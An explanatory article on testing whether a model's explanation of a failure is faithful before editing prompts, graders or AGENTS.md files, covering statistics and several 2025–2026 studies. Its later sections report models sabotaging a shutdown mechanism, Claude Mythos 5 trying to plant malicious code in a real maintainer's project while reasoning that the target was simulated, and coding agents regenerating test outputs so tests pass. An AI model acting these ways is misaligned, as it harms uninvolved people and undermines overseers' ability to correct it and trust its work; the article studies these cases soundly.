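A judge can also give a correct explanation and still return the wrong verdict. In one of Han and Kim's preliminary checks, a response was supposed to fail if it asked the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response had done so and should fail, then marked the criterion as met. A developer who read only the verdict might rewrite the criterion, even though the judge's explanation had applied it correctly.

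A revised rubric can also fit one example too closely. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a model that compared responses with a single expert's answer and added criteria for any flaws the rubric didn't cover. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which could penalise other correct answers. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model learned to write rubrics that separate better responses from worse ones, and its maths rubrics came to put 80% of the weight on one criterion containing the expected answer. If that answer were wrong, most of the score would depend on a mistake.

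*SkillCoach* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. After a model revised its rubrics for judging agent runs, their coverage of the key points in a human-approved reference rose from 72% to 84%. Another model checked the coverage, but it used the reference as a standard from outside the rubrics.

### When to change a test

A change to a test should have a reason that would still hold if nobody had seen the failing output. For example, the reference calculation may contain an error, or the accounts department may have said that either date is acceptable. A model's explanation can prompt the developer to look for such a reason, but it doesn't count as one, because a model can describe almost any test as unclear. After the change, the developer should rescore the old and new versions of the system with the same grader.

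The revised test also needs to reject outputs known to be bad. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that handles incoming email. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the function's whole body with a line that returns 0. For the invoice pipeline, the developer could keep a few deliberately wrong answers, including some with wrong due dates, and confirm after each change that the grader still fails them.

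Coding agents changed at least one test file in 37% of the 1,259 performance fixes examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). Most of the test files that Codex changed came from one project and were stored copies of a program's expected output, which Codex had regenerated. Regenerating them can be legitimate, but it makes the test agree with whatever the program now does, so somebody has to check the new output. Agents can also miss tests that need changing. In a case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), three agents repaired the failing tests, but none updated an outdated test that still passed.

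### Do standing instruction files help?

Many software projects keep instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which is a natural place to save a rule after an agent has explained a mistake. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured whether such files help. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established set of programming problems from popular projects, and on 138 new tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had included such a file. The agents worked with no file, with a file that a model had written using the vendor's recommended procedure, or, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

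| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | SWE-bench | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Model-written | New tasks | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developer-written | New tasks | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | up to +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files on the same tasks (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives that gap as 7%, although the averages in the table imply about 4 points.

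The files failed even though agents followed them. Agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. Most model-written files included an overview of the code, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend omitting model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that aren't already in the project's documentation.

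This is only indirect evidence about rules saved after failures, because the models wrote their files after surveying the code. The study also used Python projects and models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study from the same year that found improvements in time and token use.

### A memory built from failures

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested something closer to saving a lesson after each failure. Their system, ACE, maintains a "playbook" of short items, such as strategies, facts and common mistakes, and updates it in a cycle:

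1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook and notes which items helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the trace and draws lessons from successes and errors.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into new or amended items, which ordinary code merges into the playbook.

Each item has counters for how often the model found it helpful or harmful, and the program removes near-duplicates.

On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had the correct answers and to 57.2% when it didn't. An AppWorld agent writes code that either runs or fails, so the Reflector had some evidence of what had gone wrong even without the answers. Results were more mixed on two financial tasks. FiNER involves labelling items in company reports with one of 139 types, and Formula involves financial calculations.

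| How ACE built the playbook | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| In advance, with correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| In advance, without answers | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| During the test, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| During the test, without answers | 67.3% | 78.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the fall to 67.3% that misleading lessons can pollute the playbook when feedback is unreliable. But ACE gained at least 11 points on Formula without correct answers, and in the same FiNER condition it produced small gains with the other three models they tried. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier memory system, provides stronger support for their conclusion. Without correct answers, it lowered FiNER accuracy with all four models, by 2.4 to 10.8 points.

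ACE still improved accuracy when a fair number of its lessons were bad. When the researchers told the Reflector to write a harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1%, well above the 70.7% without a playbook. It fell below that level, to 66.7%, only when every lesson was harmful. This suggests that developers who save an occasional false explanation can still benefit from their other rules, as long as most of those are sound.

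An agent can lose accuracy when it rewrites its whole memory at each update. In one run, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which works this way, shortened its memory from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. A developer who asks a model to tidy up a long AGENTS.md file should therefore check what the model deleted.

### What happens as rules accumulate

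Even when every rule is sensible, a longer list gives a model more chances to break one. If it follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it follows all of them is

P(all followed) = pⁿ

If a model followed each rule independently 98% of the time, it would follow all of 10 rules 82% of the time and all of 40 rules 45% of the time. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most advanced models satisfied every instruction in fewer than half of the coding tasks that had three or more instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, and compliance declined as the number of rules grew.

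A model can also become less likely to follow an individual rule. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimates how much worse models follow the 65th to 128th rules in a list than the first. By that estimate, a model that follows a rule 95% of the time when it comes first would follow it about 87% of the time in those later positions. GPT-4o mini followed the last rules worst, even though they were nearest to the text it had to work on. A developer who always adds new rules at the bottom may be putting the latest fix where the model is least likely to follow it.

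These results seem to conflict with ACE's gains from long playbooks. One possible reason is that every rule in the tests applied to every response, whereas many playbook items matter only for certain tasks and the model can ignore them otherwise. But more text isn't always better. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports better results than ACE with fewer tokens. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

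### When a lesson should become a permanent rule

As with prompt edits, the best candidates for agent instructions are requirements that the agent can't discover for itself but that the people responsible can confirm, such as an unusual coding convention.

A rule about how the agent should behave, such as "always reread the document before answering", depends much more on the diagnosis. It should be adopted only after the same failure has appeared in several unrelated tasks and the rule has improved results on tasks that weren't used to write it.

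Each rule should also come with a note of the failure that led to it. Otherwise, later readers may take the rule for an established fact, as happened with the false claim about logic puzzles that Melcer and colleagues traced to a mistaken critic. With the note, a developer can delete the rule, rerun the original case and similar ones, and see whether the failure returns. This is worth doing when the model changes, because the new model may never have had the problem.

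## How can an explanation be tested before anyone acts on it?

Before saving a rule or changing a grader based on a model's explanation, a developer can test the explanation by removing the cause it names. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change.

Suppose the developer with the invoice has been told that "the invoice's date" is ambiguous but hasn't changed anything yet. The table gives one way to test that explanation, which combines controls that researchers have mostly used separately.

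| Step | With the invoice | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failing case unchanged | Run the old prompt ten more times | A pass after the edit is only luck |
| Ask for several rival causes | Ambiguous wording, a lost header, a misleading example in the prompt | The first plausible answer wins because it has no competition |
| Change only the named cause | Write "issue date" instead of "date" | Another part of a larger edit did the work |
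| Try a placebo edit | Add a rule of the same length that doesn't specify which date | Any reminder about dates would have helped |
| Borrow an explanation from another failure | Have the model write a rule based on it | The model would have written a useful rule whatever the diagnosis |
| Count cases fixed and broken on held-out examples | Run the old and new prompts on 200 other invoices | The edit helps only this invoice, or breaks as much as it fixes |

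### Measuring the failure rate

If the old prompt fails on this invoice 60% of the time, a useless edit will still appear to work on 40% of single reruns. The chance that it passes five times in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so five clean reruns are good evidence that something has changed. They are much weaker evidence when the old prompt rarely fails.

| How often the old prompt fails | Chance of one lucky pass | Chance of five in a row | Passes in a row needed to bring luck below 5% |
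|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 1% | 4 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 59 |

The developer can only estimate the true failure rate. Six failures in ten runs are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The original failure shouldn't count towards the estimate, because the developer chose this invoice for having failed.

Fisher's exact test allows for this uncertainty by comparing the two sets of runs. It gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the edit had no effect. If the old prompt fails in six of ten runs and the new one in none of ten, p is 0.01. If the new one fails twice, p is 0.17, so a drop from six failures to two could easily be luck. The developer should also run both prompts on the same day, since Yang and Li saw an unchanged prompt lose 22 points in two days.

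If the old prompt passes all ten reruns, there may be nothing in the wording to explain.

### Rival causes and single changes

Rival causes are useful only if they would produce different results. If the header was lost, the converter's text will contain just one date. If an example in the prompt is the cause, deleting it should help even with the old wording. If the wording is the cause, writing "issue date" should help and deleting the example shouldn't. The developer can check the converter's text without calling the model, so that check should come first. A list of past faults, like VISTA's, can add causes the model doesn't suggest.

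The edit should then be as small as possible. A developer who adds a rule, deletes the example and reformats the invoice at once may fix the problem but won't know which change fixed it. Removing the suspected cause is also a better test than adding a warning about it. In Karvonen and colleagues' case of the misleading input names, someone who tried only the explanatory comment might have wrongly concluded that the names weren't the cause.

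The developer can also run the test in reverse by taking an invoice that the pipeline reads correctly, deleting the header from its text and checking whether the model starts returning the due date. If it does, a lost header is enough to produce the error, though something else may have caused the original one.

### Placebos and borrowed explanations

The developer's original rule was "Return the issue date, never the due date." A good placebo would be "Return the correct date, never an incorrect date." It has the same length, structure and position, but it doesn't specify which date is correct.

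The borrowed explanation tests whether the model needed the diagnosis to write the rule, while the placebo tests whether the rule's content matters. The developer gives the model the prompt, the failed invoice and the explanation of an unrelated failure, such as a receipt with a smudged year, and asks for a new rule. Ma and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by having GPT-4 reflect on fabricated errors.

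The table shows four made-up results, as failures in 20 runs on the same invoice.

| Old prompt | New rule | Placebo | Rule from borrowed explanation | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 12 | Specifying the date helped, and the explanation supplied the idea |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 1 | Specifying the date helped, but the model would have thought of it anyway |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Almost any reminder about dates helps |
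| 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | The rule doesn't address the cause |

Even the result in the top row doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the error, because the new rule may have overridden a misleading example. The placebo can't rule this out, because it is less direct than the rule. To check, the developer would have to delete the example, keep the old wording and run the invoice again.

### Counting what the edit fixed and broke

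Suppose the developer then runs both prompts on 200 held-out invoices, and the new one corrects nine errors but introduces three. Accuracy rises by three percentage points. McNemar's test shows how easily chance alone could produce this gain.

The test ignores the 188 invoices on which both prompts were right or both were wrong, because they don't favour either prompt. If the edit made no real difference, each of the other 12 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a fair coin. The question is how often 12 tosses give a split at least as uneven as nine to three. With *n* changed cases and *m* the larger of the two counts, the exact two-sided answer is

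p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m+1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* cases from *n*. Here that is

p = 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.15

A useless edit would produce a split at least as uneven as nine cases fixed and three broken about 15% of the time. The figure falls to about 4% for ten fixed and two broken, and to about 2% for 18 fixed and six broken, which is the same ratio as nine to three.

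A p of 0.15 doesn't show that the edit is useless either. If an edit fixes three cases for every one it breaks, and 12 cases change, the test will give a p below 0.05 only 39% of the time. Testing on more held-out invoices would raise that chance. Because the model's outputs are sampled randomly, some cases will also change between two runs of the same prompt. These changes are split about equally between fixes and breakages, so they don't bias the count, but they can hide a real effect.

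To show that the explanation helped, the developer has to compare the new rule directly with the placebo on the same invoices. Even if the rule beats the old prompt significantly and the placebo doesn't, the difference between the rule and the placebo may not be significant.

### Showing the model cases that worked

In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) build part of this procedure into an optimiser. Their team at LinkedIn wanted to improve the prompts of models that grade search results. The optimiser shows the reflector a group of similar cases, including both failures and successes. The reflector can use the failures to find where the prompt is weak and the successes to see what an edit must not disturb.

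A decision tree finds the group by repeatedly splitting the training examples by features of the run, such as answer length, until some branches contain mostly errors. The path to a branch is a rule that a person can read, such as "long answers where the right answer was in the retrieved text". The reflector receives this rule, a few errors and successes from the branch, and the relevant part of the prompt. The optimiser keeps the resulting edit only if it raises the validation score.

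Koh and colleagues tested one such edit on HotpotQA, using GPT-4.1 mini both to answer the questions and to write the edit. They compared it with an edit based on errors alone from the same kind of branch, and with one based on randomly chosen errors and successes. With the old prompt, the model got 51.4% of 500 held-out questions exactly right.

| What the reflector saw | Accuracy | Fixed | Broken |
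|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and successes from one branch | 60.4% | 54 | 9 |
| Random errors and successes | 59.0% | 52 | 14 |
| Errors from one branch, no successes | 54.6% | 35 | 19 |

All three edits beat the old prompt by McNemar's test, though the last only narrowly (p = 0.04). That edit raised accuracy modestly, but it also broke more than half as many answers as it fixed, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

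The difference between nine broken answers and 14 is too small to support the researchers' claim that examples from one branch produce a cleaner repair than random ones. Including successes seems to have mattered more, as edits written with them scored almost six points higher than edits written without them. But this is one run on one dataset, and other studies disagree. Zhou and Cheng found no advantage in mixing successes with failures, while Yu and colleagues did find one on AppWorld.

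The winning edit was an instruction to return only the exact short answer. Other optimisers have found the same kind of improvement on HotpotQA, and Koh and colleagues accept that almost any form of reflection would probably have found it. They didn't try a placebo, such as a generic request to be brief, so the experiment is little help in judging how much the diagnosis contributed.

The optimiser then proposed a second edit, for answers that were now too short because they left out qualifiers. The diagnosis was sensible, since an instruction to be brief could easily cause this. But on the 500 validation questions the edit fixed seven answers and broke 36, lowering accuracy from 64.0% to 58.2%, so the optimiser rejected it. A developer who had tested the edit only on a few answers with missing qualifiers could have seen it work on all of them.

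### Letting the model run the experiments

A model can also do much of the testing itself. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of tools in place of an optimiser's fixed loop. The model could run a prompt on training examples of its choice, read the results, analyse them with Python and request a validation score. It kept a file of lessons and decided what to test and when to go back to an earlier prompt.

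In the clearest example of a tested diagnosis, the agent was improving a program that trains an image classifier. The program was set to lower its learning rate (the size of each training step) gradually over 200 passes through the data. The agent timed the steps and calculated that the five-minute limit allowed only 60 to 100 passes, so training always stopped while the rate was still high. If that was the problem, a shorter schedule should help. The agent tried several values, and with the schedule set to 100 passes, accuracy rose from 65.75% to 79.86%. This tested the diagnosis because the agent changed only the schedule length, and accuracy could have failed to improve.

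The agent was less systematic with prompts. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, it added three refinements at once to its best prompt, and the validation score fell by three points. It attributed the drop to a narrower search command that missed some files, restored the earlier prompt and put back one sentence about formatting. The resulting prompt scored 71.2%, up from the earlier prompt's 63.6%. Restoring the earlier prompt was a good decision, but the agent doesn't seem to have tested the search command by itself, so its explanation for the drop remains a guess.

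The agent sometimes checked whether a good score was luck. On HotpotQA it ran its best prompt through validation again, scored 4.2 points lower, and concluded that it needed consistent gains of three to five points before trusting a change. On AIME, however, it read too much into a small difference. It added advice for particular kinds of maths problem, and accuracy rose in training, but the validation score was 50.2%, against 51.1% for the original prompt. The agent recorded as a lasting lesson that such advice hurts on new problems, and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt. Validation consisted of 45 problems with five attempts each, so the scores differed by only two answers out of 225. The training gain didn't carry over, but that difference is too small to show that the advice did harm.

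Li and colleagues make a similar mistake when they assess the agent's final choice on AIME. The agent submitted a new, unvalidated prompt that combined what it had learned, rather than the prompt with the best validation score. The new prompt scored 52.0% on the test, and the best-validated one scored 49.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the validation scores. But the test had only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the gap is 78 correct answers out of 150 against 74. A single problem solved on all five attempts with the new prompt and only once with the other would account for the whole gap.

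Over three runs per task, the agent beat GEPA on all four prompt tasks with the same number of calls to the model being prompted. It led by between one and two points on three of them and by 11 points on Terminal-Bench. It is hard to say how much of the lead came from experimenting. Removing the Python tool lowered the agent's score by 0.7 points on AIME and 2.2 on Terminal-Bench, but the agent could still test prompts on examples of its choice without the tool. Removing its memory lowered the scores more, by 2.7 and 5.2 points.

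### Confusion or self-preservation?

Two investigations of alarming behaviour tested a suspected cause by changing what the model read and running it again. The suspected cause held up well in one, but in the other, correcting the model's apparent mistake didn't change what it did.

In 2025 Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) suspected a simpler cause, that the model was told to solve the problems and warned that it was about to be shut down, without a clear indication of which took priority. They had read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while resisting, which repeatedly mentioned the need to finish its main task or save its progress.

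They built a similar test, in which asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| With a warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| With shutdown placed above all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

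A run passed only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem. Even a quick look at the files counted as a failure, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs.

The last two versions best separate the explanations. A strong drive to survive should have lowered compliance when the model learned that it would be wiped, but compliance didn't fall. The final version removes the conflict without adding a forceful instruction, which avoids one reader's objection in the comments that an explicit order can outweigh a motive without showing that the motive is absent. A rule about dates that overrides a bad example raises the same difficulty.

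The third version also told Gemini to keep asking for problems. The model had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown, so that clarification may explain part of the rise from 84% to 100%. The experiment can't distinguish a model that is confused about its priorities from one that avoids a shutdown because it reasons that this would stop it finishing, since both would comply once the problems were done. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

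The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. This was a useful check because the researchers had adjusted the wording while watching how Gemini responded. Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced resistance without ending it, and they worked less well than the new wording in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test. If a developer's first attempt to remove a named cause fails, they should probably try a second wording before rejecting the explanation.

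### When correcting the mistake changed nothing

The other investigation concerned an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", so an obvious explanation is that it attacked because it mistakenly thought they were simulated.

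*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at the UK AI Security Institute. On long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added zero to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet access was real. From each version, the model either continued the task, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or answered direct questions about the maintainer.

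With about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section to all 16 that instructed it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs.

If the mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. The model's answers to the direct questions show that it could use the added information. Without those answers, the clarifications might have failed simply because the model overlooked or misunderstood them. But the answers don't show what it assumed while working. In some runs it noticed the contradictions in its summary and still reasoned that the target was simulated. The researchers suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task, but they call their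 evidence for its origin fairly indirect.

For a developer, the gap between answers and behaviour is the more practical result. Someone who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have got a sensible answer that didn't predict what it was about to do. The size of the gap also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a gap when asked whether attacking would harm a real person, but it was clear in only three when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

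The investigation also includes an example of evidence that doesn't separate rival explanations. People who use AI coding assistants keep CLAUDE.md files in their projects, and so do AI agents, so finding one doesn't show whether a project's maintainer is real or simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained this file, which it took as a sign of an AI agent.

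Where a replay starts also affects its result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in nine of the 43 original runs, or 21%. The replays started after the model had planned its attack, so they measured whether it would stop rather than how often it would begin. A developer who replays an agent's run from just before the error will also tend to find a higher failure rate than one who starts from the beginning, and should compare edits from the same starting point.

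### What testing costs

For the invoice, running each of four prompts (the old one, the new rule, the placebo and the rule from a borrowed explanation) ten times takes 40 model calls. Running all four on 200 held-out invoices takes another 800. At one cent per call, the total is $8.40. Li and colleagues' agent did its own, less systematic testing for under $20 per full run. For an agent that costs $2 per run, the same 840 runs would cost $1,680. Someone also has to supply the correct answers for the held-out cases, which may cost more than the calls.

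Most explanations don't need the whole procedure. Reading the converter's text takes a minute and might be enough to confirm or rule out the explanation. If the text is complete, rerunning the old prompt ten times will show whether there is a stable failure to explain. The placebo and the borrowed explanation test why an edit worked, so they can wait until one has, and a developer who only needs a working fix can skip them. The held-out count is harder to skip if the prompt handles many kinds of invoice.

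A developer can skip formal testing of an easy edit if someone can confirm the requirement, mistakes will show up quickly, and reverting the edit would also undo any damage. The rule about issue dates probably meets these conditions. The developer can ask the accounts department which date it wants, save the old prompt, add the rule and check the next 60 invoices by hand. If the rule causes errors in 5% of invoices, the check has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if the pipeline also pays the invoices, restoring the old prompt won't reverse payments already made on the wrong day.
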